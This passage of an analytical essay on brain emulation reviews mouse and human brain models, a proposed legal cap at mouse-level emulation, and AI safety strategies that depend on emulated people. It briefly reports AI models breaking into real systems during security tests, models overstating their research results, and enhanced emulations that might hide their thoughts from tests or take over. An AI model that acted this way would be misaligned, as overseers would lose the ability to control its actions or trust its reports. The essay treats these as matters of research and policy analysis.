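The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland began in 2005, before anyone had mapped a large piece of mammalian cortex synapse by synapse, so its modellers had to generate the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how the modellers filled a virtual block of rat cortex with digital neurons of 60 types at realistic densities. Wherever an axon passed close enough to a dendrite, the program counted a possible synapse. It then deleted most of these to match the synapse density of real tissue. The modellers also tuned each cell's ion channels until the cell fired as real cells of its type do in the laboratory. A version released in 2024 has 4.2 million neurons and about 14 billion synapses.

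The modellers recreated five laboratory experiments in this simulated cortex, though they had used two of them to calibrate it. Simulated whisker touches produced activity like that in living rats, millisecond by millisecond. Switching off selected cells had the same effects as silencing them with light in real animals.

Critics object mainly to the wiring. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac argued in 2021 that the wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense, since no real rat has these connections. The project also filled gaps in its data with data from mice, older rats and neighbouring brain areas. The whisker tests are an odd choice because the model represents a part of the cortex that does not mainly process input from the whiskers.

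A model can also produce the right activity for the wrong reasons. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a circuit of three model neurons, based on one that controls a crustacean's stomach. They tried more than 20 million combinations of settings and found over 400,000 that produced the normal rhythm. The exact settings may not matter to someone who only wants normal behaviour, but they matter for drug testing, because two versions that behave alike in health can respond differently to the same drug.

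In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled a column of the mouse's primary visual cortex, using measurements from that area wherever they could. About 52,000 neurons in the middle have dendrites. Around them are 179,000 simpler neurons, each modelled as a single point, so that the column has no artificial edge. Filters convert any film into the spikes that the thalamus would send to the cortex. The team adjusted the connection strengths layer by layer until the firing matched electrode recordings, then compared how the model and real mice responded to moving stripes. The work led to several predictions about the wiring, some of which independent experiments later confirmed.

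Billeh's team also built a version using only point neurons with the same wiring, and its firing rates were similar to those of the detailed version. Modeling dendrites therefore added little on this measure, though it might matter more for studying learning or drugs that act on ion channels. Matching firing rates was also a weak test. In 2023 Atle Rimehaug and colleagues found that the detailed version produced the wrong pattern of electrical currents across the cortical layers. They improved the model by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from outside the column.

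In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has more than nine million neurons with dendrites, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The team took the cells' properties from the institute's cell-type database and the links between regions from its connectivity atlas, which does not show individual synapses. The average simulated neuron has about 2,900 synapses, whereas Loomba and colleagues counted about 12,000 on a mouse pyramidal neuron. The team suggests using the model to study how seizures spread, but the announcement includes only a simulation of the cortex at rest and no comparison with recordings. The simulation is strong evidence that computers can handle a mouse cortex at this level of detail, but so far it reveals little about how the cortex works.

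### A digital twin of mouse vision

Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) built a *digital twin* without using the wiring. A digital twin is a model fitted to recordings from particular brains to predict their responses. They used about 900 minutes of recordings from some 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. One part of the model uses the position of the mouse's pupil to calculate what reaches its retina, and another accounts for its running and alertness. A central network, shared by eight mice, processes the image, and a final part uses the result to predict each recorded neuron's activity. To model another mouse, the team kept the central network and refitted only the other parts, which took much less data.

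The twin predicted responses to films that were not in its training data, and even to new kinds of image such as moving dots. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) compares it to a flight simulator. Researchers can show the twin far more images than they could show a mouse, then test the most interesting ones on the animal.

The twin has also helped explain the wiring. Before mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, researchers recorded activity in the same tissue. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used the twin to work out which visual features each recorded neuron prefers, and compared the results with the map. Neurons with similar preferences were connected more often than their positions alone would predict, even across different layers and areas.

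The digital twin doesn't model synapses or receptors, so researchers can't remove or block them. It can predict what a neuron does when the mouse watches a film, but not what happens if a drug weakens one type of connection. A human twin would have the same limitation, however many recordings it was trained on.

### Inferring function from structure

Living tissue scatters light, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the mouse's brain. Electrodes reach deeper but pick up a few thousand cells at most. So even with a complete wiring map, modellers would lack recordings from most of the mouse's neurons.

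*Structure-to-function inference* is the proposed way to fill this gap. Researchers record from a small piece of living brain, then map the same piece under a microscope. This gives them, for each neuron or synapse, a set of visible features *s* (such as size, shape and proteins) and a set of measured properties *θ* (such as strength and firing threshold). They fit a rule

*θ* ≈ *f*(*s*)

and check it on cells that they left out of the fitting. If it works, they apply it to the rest of the brain, where they know only *s*.

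Parts of such a rule already exist. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then measured the synapses between them. They found that a synapse's strength was roughly proportional to its area. A modeller could use this to improve on Shiu's fly model, which treats every synapse as equally strong. Other properties depend on receptors and ion channels, which electron microscopes do not show. *Expansion microscopy* swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve fine detail, and it has revealed more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain. Nobody yet knows which proteins the rule would need to include, or how many.

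The best demonstration so far comes from the fruit fly. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of its visual system from their wiring, without fitting the model to recordings of neural activity. They gave all cells of the same type the same properties, which left only 734 numbers to adjust until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the model's cells then responded as their counterparts in real flies do, including the cells known to detect the direction of motion.

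This success will be hard to repeat in a mouse. The fly's visual system repeats nearly the same circuit 721 times, and the team could guess what it is for. It is much less clear what task to train a model of a mouse's frontal cortex on. The fly model also depended heavily on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

The mouse would be the first real test of the approach, because its brain is the first in the sequence from worm to human that is too large to record in full. Researchers can check a model's predictions against most of a zebrafish's brain, but in a mouse they would have to rely on the rule for most cells and check only samples. If the rule made good predictions in parts of the mouse brain that weren't used to derive it, that would be the first evidence that researchers can emulate a brain without recording all of it, as they would have to do for a human.

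### What carries over to humans

Much of the method for emulating a mouse brain would also work for a human one. Laboratories could use similar techniques to preserve and image the tissue, and similar software to trace neurons and run the model. Researchers would also learn from the mouse which biological details matter. If a mouse emulation predicted behaviour well without glia, modellers would have a reason to try leaving them out of a human one. The mouse cap allows all of this work.

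The numbers in the rule would not transfer so easily. Human layer 5 neurons have fewer ion channels than their size predicts, so a rule fitted to mice would give them the wrong electrical properties. Random errors across thousands of synapses would largely average out, but even a small consistent bias can matter because excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. For example, a neuron that receives 100 units of excitation and 90 of inhibition has a net input of 10. If the rule overstates every excitatory synapse by 5%, excitation rises to 105 and the net input to 15, an error of 50%.

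Researchers can correct such biases by recording from a neuron in a slice of human tissue removed during surgery and then imaging the same cell, which gives them a human version of the rule. The cap also allows this method, but it would work best for the areas that surgeons operate on. For the human brainstem, modellers would have to assume that human and mouse cells differ in the same way as they do in the cortex, or find other evidence.

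Data for checking an emulation are also much scarcer for humans than for mice. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 11 laboratories, inserted probes 547 times to record from 267 brain areas in 115 mice performing the same task. Jason Chung and colleagues (2022) recorded 596 neurons in eight patients during surgery, for 10 to 20 minutes per patient. Researchers can switch chosen cells on or off with light in a mouse, but not in a person. A human emulation's spoken reports would be a useful check, though Zanichelli and colleagues warn that correct behaviour alone does not prove the mechanism is right.

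The last obstacle is scale. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's, and its axons can be far longer, which gives tracing software more chances to make an error. If the software traces a mouse axon to its end without error 90% of the time, and errors are equally likely at every point along the axon, it would trace one ten times as long without error only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Laboratories would therefore need better tracing software as well as more microscopes.

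### Human models built from scans

There is no wiring map of the human brain, so modellers have used brain scans instead. The largest such model, from Fudan University in Shanghai, is described in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). It simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a supercomputer. The team used an MRI scan to set the number of neurons in each three-millimetre cube of brain. They used diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, to set the probability of a connection between any two cubes. The program then placed individual synapses at random according to those probabilities.

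The model represents each neuron as a simple point. Neurons in its cortex receive about 1,000 synapses each, compared with the roughly 15,000 that Loomba and colleagues counted on human pyramidal cells. One second of brain activity takes 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fire about seven times a second, and nearly two minutes when they fire 30 times a second.

The Fudan team tuned the model to match functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. For a volunteer rating pictures, the simulated and real signals correlated at 0.98 in the regions that received the model's input and 0.75 across the cortex. The 0.98 means little, because the team had chosen the input to reproduce the scans in those regions. A companion paper, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), reports an average correlation of 0.93 across the resting brain, but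 this also measures how well the model fits data used to tune it.

Predicting the ratings themselves is a better test. The model's predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.655 (p = 0.006). Those figures imply only about 16 data points, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The companion paper found a correlation of 0.575 on a task score, with about 31 data points. The model evidently captures something about the task, but these results do not show that it needs 86 billion neurons to do so.

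For some purposes, a model of the human brain can have fewer neurons than a mouse has. *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) uses a model with 9.45 million neurons to study *criticality*, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads without limit. The model has 25,000 neurons for each of 378 brain areas, which is enough to study how signals travel across the whole brain.

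Epilepsy models are simpler still and have come closest to helping patients. When drugs fail, surgeons may remove the tissue where seizures begin, but it can be hard to find. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille builds a *virtual epileptic patient* from a person's scans and from recordings made with electrodes inside the brain. In a simplified version of the model, each region *i* has an activity *x*ᵢ and a slower variable *z*ᵢ that obeys

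τ d*z*ᵢ/d*t* = 4(*x*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) − *z*ᵢ − *K* Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

A seizure can start in a region when *z*ᵢ falls low enough. This happens more easily if the region is excitable (a high *e*ᵢ), or if a strongly connected neighbour is already having a seizure, because *x*ⱼ then exceeds *x*ᵢ. The patient's scan supplies the connections *C*ᵢⱼ, and *K* sets their overall strength. The modellers find the values of *e*ᵢ that best reproduce the patient's recorded seizures, and the regions with the highest values are the suspected sources. They can then simulate surgery by deleting regions from the model.

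Huifang Wang, Jirsa and colleagues tested this on the records of 53 patients in 2023. Doctors had also identified about 60% of the regions that the model identified. The study then compared the model's results with the outcomes of 25 patients who had undergone surgery. In those whose seizures stopped, surgeons had removed about 97% of the tissue that the model identified, while in those whose seizures continued, they had left about 41% of it. This suggests that the model sometimes finds seizure-causing tissue that surgeons miss, but because the study used past operations, it can't show that following the model would have cured anyone. To find out, the group launched a clinical trial called EPINOV, with a planned enrolment of 356 patients.

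Coarse models can also help researchers study drugs. In 2018 Gustavo Deco and colleagues added a map of serotonin 2A receptors, the main target of LSD, to a model of the human brain with one unit per region. Making each region more responsive in proportion to its receptor density helped the model reproduce brain scans of volunteers who had taken the drug. Maps of other serotonin receptors worked less well, as did shuffled versions of the 2A map. Using human receptor data avoided one of the main differences between mouse and human cortex, but the model could not show which cells in a region the drug affects.

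### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The most ambitious plan for a model based on scans dates from November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours per person. The article also notes doubts about the project's feasibility and scientific value. The project has no results yet. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit volunteers.

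The team will combine powerful MRI scanners, which locate brain activity to within about a millimetre but are slow, with a helmet of magnetic sensors that tracks activity millisecond by millisecond but locates it poorly. In the first of ten planned rounds, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. The researchers will use the data to train a large artificial neural network, then test it on new conditions and on other laboratories' data.

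The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model constrained by both kinds of scan, and by behaviour, could reveal activity in more detail than either scan, perhaps rivalling electrodes inside the brain. If so, researchers could get much of what they want from a human emulation without building one.

There is a mathematical reason for doubt. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and a scan measures something close to their combined activity:

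*y*(*t*) = *r*₁(*t*) + *r*₂(*t*) + … + *r*ₙ(*t*)

If two neurons swapped their activity, *y* would stay the same. Precise timing and behavioural data rule out some possibilities, but not all. The model might therefore predict activity well at a somewhat finer scale than the scanner's and still be wrong about individual cells. The cap would allow the team to check this against recordings from surgical patients.

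Daniel Yamins, one of the project's researchers, told Chan that he wants to know where to intervene in a diseased brain to make it healthy. This is harder than predicting a scan. Two regions may be active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and recordings of undisturbed brains often can't distinguish these cases. Stimulating one region changes the other only if the first drives the second. To answer Yamins's question reliably, the project would need data from people whose brains doctors have stimulated, for example with magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes.

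### Which models a cap would leave legal

None of these human models is based on an accurate map of the synapses, so all of them would remain legal under the mouse cap, though a carelessly written law might ban some of them. The table compares the cap with two simpler rules that a legislature might adopt instead.

| Human model | Units | Mouse cap | Ban on human models with more neurons than a mouse | Ban on all models of the whole human brain |
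|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Twin Brain, full size | 86 billion simple neurons | Legal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Digital Twin Brain, small version | 9.45 million simple neurons | Legal | Legal | Forbidden |
| Virtual epileptic patient | About 160 regions | Legal | Legal | Forbidden |
| Stanford's planned model | Artificial neural network | Legal | Legal | Forbidden |

A ban on all whole-brain models would do the most harm for the least moral benefit, because it would stop the epilepsy work even though a model with two numbers per region is very unlikely to be capable of suffering. A limit on the number of neurons would forbid only the largest model in the table, whose size has so far added little to its medical value. But it would be a poor measure of moral risk, since a crude network with random wiring would count as riskier than a faithful emulation of a small part of the human brain.

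The mouse cap also needs careful wording. The definition of an emulation doesn't specify a level of detail, so a lawyer could argue that the epilepsy model is an emulation at the level of regions. A statute could prevent this by counting a model as an emulation only if it simulates individual neurons and uses measured wiring.

If coarse models stay legal, how much medicine would lose from the cap depends on what single-neuron detail would add. That detail would probably add least for treatments that act on a whole region, such as surgery, and most for drugs that affect neighbouring cells differently. The failed schizophrenia drug emraclidine may be an example of the latter, because a model with one unit per region can't show how M1 and M4 receptors on different cells affect the same circuit.

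Researchers can recover some of this detail by placing a small, detailed model inside a coarse one. In 2022 Jil Meier and colleagues put a spiking-neuron model of the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, into a coarse model of the rest of the human brain. They used the combined model to simulate deep brain stimulation. A similar hybrid could contain a cubic millimetre of human cortex with measured wiring and human ion channels. The coarse model would supply the long-range input that a surgical slice has lost, and the hybrid would stay within the cap because its detailed part is so small.

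Such a hybrid would work best for a treatment whose important effects begin in one place. A drug that changes the same type of cell throughout the cortex would be harder to model, because the coarse part of the model would have to represent those changes without containing the cells. Only a whole-brain emulation could follow the drug's effects on every cell at once, and the cap would forbid running one of a human brain.

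## Theoretical arguments: AI safety strategies that need a human emulation

Medical researchers would use a human emulation to see what happens inside a brain, but some people who work on AI safety want one because it could think, talk and make decisions like a person. They worry about *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and about *alignment*, the problem of giving such a system goals that match human values. An emulated person would have human goals from the start. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting that Sandberg co-chaired, describes emulation as a way to make software "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

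Nobody could legally try this if emulation were capped at the mouse. How much that matters depends on what the emulated person would be used for, and on how well living people or other AI systems could do the same job.

### Copying trusted people

The simplest proposal is to emulate people with good judgement and run many copies of them. The copies could do safety research or supervise AI systems by checking their work and rating their answers. AI systems produce more than living people can check, and Foresight Institute lists larger-scale oversight among the possible uses of emulation.

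Speed is a large part of the appeal of human emulations. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines an arms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. She compares this to the race for the atomic bomb, which the United States built about four years before any other country. If a project had the same lead and its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures before a rival caught up.

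For a safety strategy based on human emulation to work, the emulation must keep the donor's character and skills. It must also be fast and cheap enough to matter, arrive before dangerous AI does, and stay trustworthy in a life unlike any that a person has led.

Even people who take the plan seriously doubt that it would be stable. Salamon points out that emulated researchers could also build AGI sooner, and that copies of a single person could take over through economic power or hacking. In *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy has little reason to protect itself at the group's expense if it is easy to replace and the other copies share its aims. Shulman thinks such groups could override human values, though they could also help solve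 problems that need global coordination.

Theft is another danger. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can secure their computers and destabilising if they can't. A stolen copy of a trusted researcher would still have all the researcher's skills.

### Enhancing an emulation into a superintelligence

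A more ambitious plan is to turn the emulation itself into the superintelligence. Nick Bostrom calls this *augmentation* in *Superintelligence* (2014). Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable goals and makes it more intelligent. John Danaher's guide to the relevant chapter, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), covers it alongside three other ways to give a machine safe goals: writing the goals down directly, limiting the machine's ambitions, and having the machine work out good goals for itself.

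Bostrom suggests enhancing emulations in small steps. Engineers would change a few copies slightly, perhaps with the digital equivalent of a drug, and other copies would test them. If the changed copies still had acceptable values, the engineers would make the next change. Less enhanced copies would keep authority over more enhanced ones throughout.

Small steps help only if the tests are good. Suppose each step preserves the person's values with probability *p* and nobody notices the failures. After *n* steps, the values survive with probability

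*p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and 100 steps, the chance of success is 37%. If the tests caught nine out of ten failures in time to undo them, it would be about 90%. But the enhanced copies would get better at hiding their thoughts, so the tests might catch fewer failures as the process went on.

Nobody knows what *p* would be. A brain probably lacks neat modules that an engineer could upgrade one at a time. Salamon compares it to "spaghetti code" and warns that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

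### Keeping a specimen of human values

Leaving the emulation as it is and studying it would be less risky. AI developers can't write down everything that people care about, but an emulated person could judge any case they described. Developers could ask the same question in a hundred different wordings, resetting the emulation each time so that it never remembered the earlier ones. They could also trace the neural events behind each answer. They would then use the answers to guide the training of other AI systems.

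The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a formal version in 2012, which Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*. The AI's goal would be to do whatever a particular person would recommend after thinking for a very long time in a simulated environment. This would require a detailed mathematical definition of that person's brain. The AI could then estimate the recommendation without running the brain, as people can estimate a sum that is too long to work out.

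In theory, this version could still work if emulation stopped at the mouse, because that limit allows the file. But the file would be untested, and an AI that estimated the recommendation carefully enough might effectively be running the emulation.

Any donor brain raises the question of whose values it represents. One person is a poor sample of humanity, and each additional donor has to die before technicians can scan the brain.

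### What a mouse or a monkey could supply

A mouse emulation could not replace the human in any of these plans, because it could not judge whether an AI system should obey an order or put that judgement into words. Modellers could add human ion channels to it, but not human judgement, which comes from decades of life among other people. Mouse research could still help explain how brains produce social instincts, but that is a different route to safer AI.

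A monkey emulation would add little. Macaques form alliances, keep track of rank and care for their young, so an emulated macaque might show how a primate brain weighs another animal's interests. But it couldn't review an AI system's code or explain why it objects to a plan. Its best use would be to let engineers enhance it step by step and see whether its temperament survived before they tried this on a human emulation. That would be useful only if enhancing a human emulation were legal.

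| Strategy | What it takes from the person | Mouse emulation | Monkey emulation | Best substitute under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying trusted people | Expertise, judgement and language | Nothing | Nothing | Living experts with AI tools |
| Enhancing an emulation | Human values in a mind that engineers can improve | Nothing | A rehearsal of the method | Other ways of aligning AI |
| Keeping a specimen | Verdicts on new cases and their causes | Nothing | Some primate social motives | Interviews, experiments and language models |

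A permanent cap therefore removes all three strategies in any practical form. A temporary one would only postpone them.

### Would emulation first be safer?

Bostrom was himself unsure that the world should want human emulations before AI. He thought they would probably make the later arrival of AI less dangerous, but their own arrival would be dangerous too. If emulation leads to catastrophe with probability *e*, and the AI that follows does so with probability *a*, the total risk is

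1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)

For example, suppose AI carries a 20% risk without emulation and a 12% risk with it. If emulation itself carries a 10% risk, the total is 21%, so pursuing emulation first gains nothing. If emulation carries a 5% risk, the total is 16%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Bostrom found the emulation route attractive only for someone quite pessimistic about humanity's chances of managing AI directly.

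Emulation research could also produce *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any person's brain. In 2017, Daniel Eth compared neuromorphic AI with emulation and with AI designed from scratch. He reported Bostrom's argument that it is the least safe of the three, because it would be messier than a designed system and would not inherit a person's values. Stopping emulation at the mouse would offer little protection against neuromorphic AI, because researchers could learn many of the same principles from a mouse brain.

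### What an emulated researcher would cost

The most detailed assessment of these strategies, a 2026 memo by Damon Binder, is unfavourable. Binder, a physicist by training, is a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to his AI Frontiers profile. He estimated what a human emulation would cost to run and asked what it could do that AI systems could not. He made many of the calculations with help from the AI model Claude and calls them rough.

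Binder starts from a scenario by Zanichelli and colleagues in which each neuron has five compartments. A simple program would update all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. That takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a better program would update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. This saves so much arithmetic that memory becomes the limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and at about 20 bytes per synapse the emulation needs

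(1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 20) / (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 40,000 chips

If modellers could delete the weakest synapses without changing the person, 10,000 or 20,000 chips might be enough, though nobody has shown that this would work. A chip rents for about $2 an hour, so running the emulation would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour.

It could not run very fast either. The program has to update the neurons once for every 100 microseconds of the emulated person's time, and Binder estimates that calculating the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each update has to finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times human speed, it has to finish within 10, which is too short even for the neurons.

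The cost of an hour of the emulated person's work is the hourly running cost divided by the speed:

| Chips | Running cost per hour | Cost per hour of work at human speed | Cost per hour of work at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $16,000 |

Binder puts a senior professional's time at about $200 an hour. In the middle row, an emulation of that professional costs 40 to 200 times as much. A 2,000-hour working year would cost $16 million at the higher speed, compared with $400,000 for the living person.

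These figures greatly weaken the argument from speed. At five times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead becomes 20 years of thinking time, not 4,000. There would also be few copies. Binder puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of that would run 20 emulations, which could do as much thinking as about 100 people, at a cost of $7 billion a year.

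Binder's comparison is open to objection because it uses today's prices for a machine he thinks is decades away. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the 40-fold cost gap between an emulated professional and a living one would close in about 11 years. The gap between emulation and AI would remain, however, because cheaper chips make AI cheaper too. Binder estimates that the 20,000 chips needed to emulate one person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. At the Foresight workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulation makes economic sense only if it costs no more than AGI.

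### Research by AI systems in late 2026

When Salamon and Shulman made their argument, no AI system could do research, so emulated people seemed the natural way to get large amounts of it. In September 2026, however, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Employing 10,000 emulated people for 88 hours at $8,000 an hour each would cost about $7 billion.

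AI systems are also good at parts of AI research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks and compared it with the best attempt on each by 24 human experts. The model chose its experiments so well that it needed less than half as much computing power as the best human attempts.

AI agents are less reliable when a project needs a new idea and an honest account of whether it worked. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain and overstated their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions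 rejected both results.

An emulated scientist might do better at these things, but so would a living one, at a fortieth of the price or less. AI can already supply much of the other work, so the case for emulated researchers now depends on a shortage of trusted human judgement. Such a shortage is plausible, because if thousands of AI agents produce safety research around the clock, the few people qualified to judge it will fall behind. Even then, 20 extra emulations might not relieve the shortage much.

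### Is a copied person easier to trust?

Binder doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI system. Small changes in brain chemistry, such as those caused by antidepressants or lack of sleep, alter people's moods, memory and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change could therefore start out like the donor and gradually become a different person, or it could act as if drunk from the start. Even a perfect copy would face extraordinary circumstances. A person's 40 years of good behavior are little evidence of how they would behave after learning that they are software and that there are 19 other copies of them.

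He also argues that developers have far more insight into how language models work internally, and have put much more effort into designing and testing them. This half of his case is weaker. An emulation is software too, so researchers could record every spike in it, though they would lack good tools for interpreting its thoughts. Testing AI has also proved difficult. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they were not.

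Human emulations and AI are therefore more closely matched on trust than on cost. But living people would still be available if emulation stopped at the mouse, and they are a better benchmark for emulations than AI is, because a trusted scientist who has never been scanned has no copying errors.

A human emulation could serve as a specimen of human values, though Binder points out that language models have learned a great deal about these values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people. Only an emulation could answer the same question a hundred times, with no memory of its earlier answers, while researchers recorded its neurons. That would help researchers study how people make moral judgements, but it would not solve the harder part of alignment, which is getting an AI system to act on human values it can already describe.

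### Cheaper copies, a pause and long reflection

Some of Binder's conclusions would change if emulations became much cheaper. Engineers might lower the cost by *distilling* an emulation, which means training a smaller artificial network to imitate it. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that about 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match what the human brain does, about 600 times fewer than Binder's middle estimate for an emulation. If the cost fell in proportion, running the smaller network for an hour would cost about $70, less than the professional's $200.

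Binder thinks distillation might reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. He is much less confident that it would capture how someone's beliefs and loyalties develop over months, which matters more if the copy is to supervise AI. Engineers might have to run the full emulation through years of experience to collect examples of such changes.

The cap would allow a distilled person, because the small network would be a simulation, but would forbid running the emulation that trains it. Engineers could instead train a network on recordings of a living volunteer, but that network would have to extrapolate whatever the recordings leave out.

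The strategies look much better in a world that has paused AI development. If governments stopped companies from building more capable AI, emulated people would no longer have to compete with it, and there might be time to develop emulations. Binder regards this as the best case for emulation but gives it a probability of only about 1%. He multiplies a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle by a 10% chance that world politics would then permit a pause. Both figures are guesses, and raising each to 30% would give 9%.

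The pause would also have to last until a human emulation was built. If that took 20 years and the pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the probability of it lasting long enough would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The loss from stopping at the mouse is therefore concentrated in a narrow set of futures, where governments hold back AI for decades and emulation works. In those futures the loss could be large, because emulation might be the only remaining route to a trustworthy superintelligence.

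Binder's memo covers only the period in which people first build AGI and superintelligence. It leaves out the *long reflection*, the philosopher Toby Ord's term in *The Precipice* (2020) for a period in which humanity, once safe from immediate catastrophe, works out what kind of future it wants. Emulated people could contribute by following an argument for centuries, or by exploring several answers in parallel from the same starting point. But living people can also sustain reflection for centuries by teaching their successors, and in this scenario nobody is in a hurry. It would also be especially hard to verify that an emulation had kept its donor's values for that long, since no living person would be the same age for comparison.

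### Aligning an emulated person

If a pause did lead companies to human emulation, the result might look like the fictional story of Emma. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) uses the story to show how attempts to make a mind safe can wrong it. In the story, AI causes a series of disasters in the 2030s and governments ban more advanced models. By 2080, a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. The ban does not cover emulation, so the company moves on to humans.

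Emma is a blend of brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first her mind barely works, and the company OpenMind adjusts it by trial and error until she can think clearly. It then tests her values by tricking her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, alters her brain and tries again. It also exposes her to betrayal and bereavement to check that she stays loyal under stress. Finally, it rents out copies of her, some to armies and totalitarian governments.

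Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this, including deception, brainwashing, confinement, exploitation and the destruction of unwanted copies. Many are difficult to remove because they serve a purpose. For example, a test of whether Emma would behave well outside the laboratory works best if she believes she is outside it. OpenMind could ask for her consent, but the tests require deceiving her, so her consent would not be informed. It would also have to shape her mind before she could consent at all. Giving later copies a pleasant life would not make up for the harm, because the copies already deleted would gain nothing.

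The argument holds even if we are unsure whether Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50% probability that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to assign less than a 1% probability that her interests are comparable to a human's. In the last stage of testing, her copies live through about 10 billion years of experience. Even at 1%, the expected harm is equivalent to mistreating a person for 100 million years.

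At Binder's estimated costs, nobody could treat Emma this way. An earlier stage of her training fits 10 million years of experience into about two years. Running that stage at five times human speed would take a million emulations and about 500 times the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026. Mistreatment on that scale would become possible only if emulations became very cheap, and most of the safety strategies also need very cheap emulations.

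Emma's story is a stronger objection to enhancing an emulation than to copying a trusted volunteer. A faithful copy would already have the donor's values, so there would be less reason to brainwash it. The donor could also agree to the work before dying. But engineers would probably produce many damaged copies before a faithful one, and they would have to decide what to do with each. They would also want to test and monitor the faithful copy before giving it authority over AI systems. As with emulated patients, the copy might not agree even if the donor had consented.

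A mouse cap would prevent companies from deceiving, confining or deleting emulated people like Emma, which is a moral gain to weigh against the lost strategies. The cap alone would not stop them from doing the same to Antony, the other character in the paper. He is an advanced successor to today's language models, with several of the features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning him could wrong him in many of the same ways, and they suggest a moratorium on both kinds of system until developers have a plan for treating them well.

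## Theoretical arguments: what mouse-level work alone would do for AI safety

Engineers might not need to copy a person to build a safe AI if they understood why people care about one another. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects to find much of the explanation in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the regions where mice and humans are most alike. If he is right, laboratories could do useful safety research without emulating a primate. But they might first discover how brains learn, and AI developers could use that knowledge to build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

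### Learning and steering

In *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, forms a *learning subsystem* that starts with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the *steering subsystem*. Genes largely determine its circuits, which supply an animal's basic drives.

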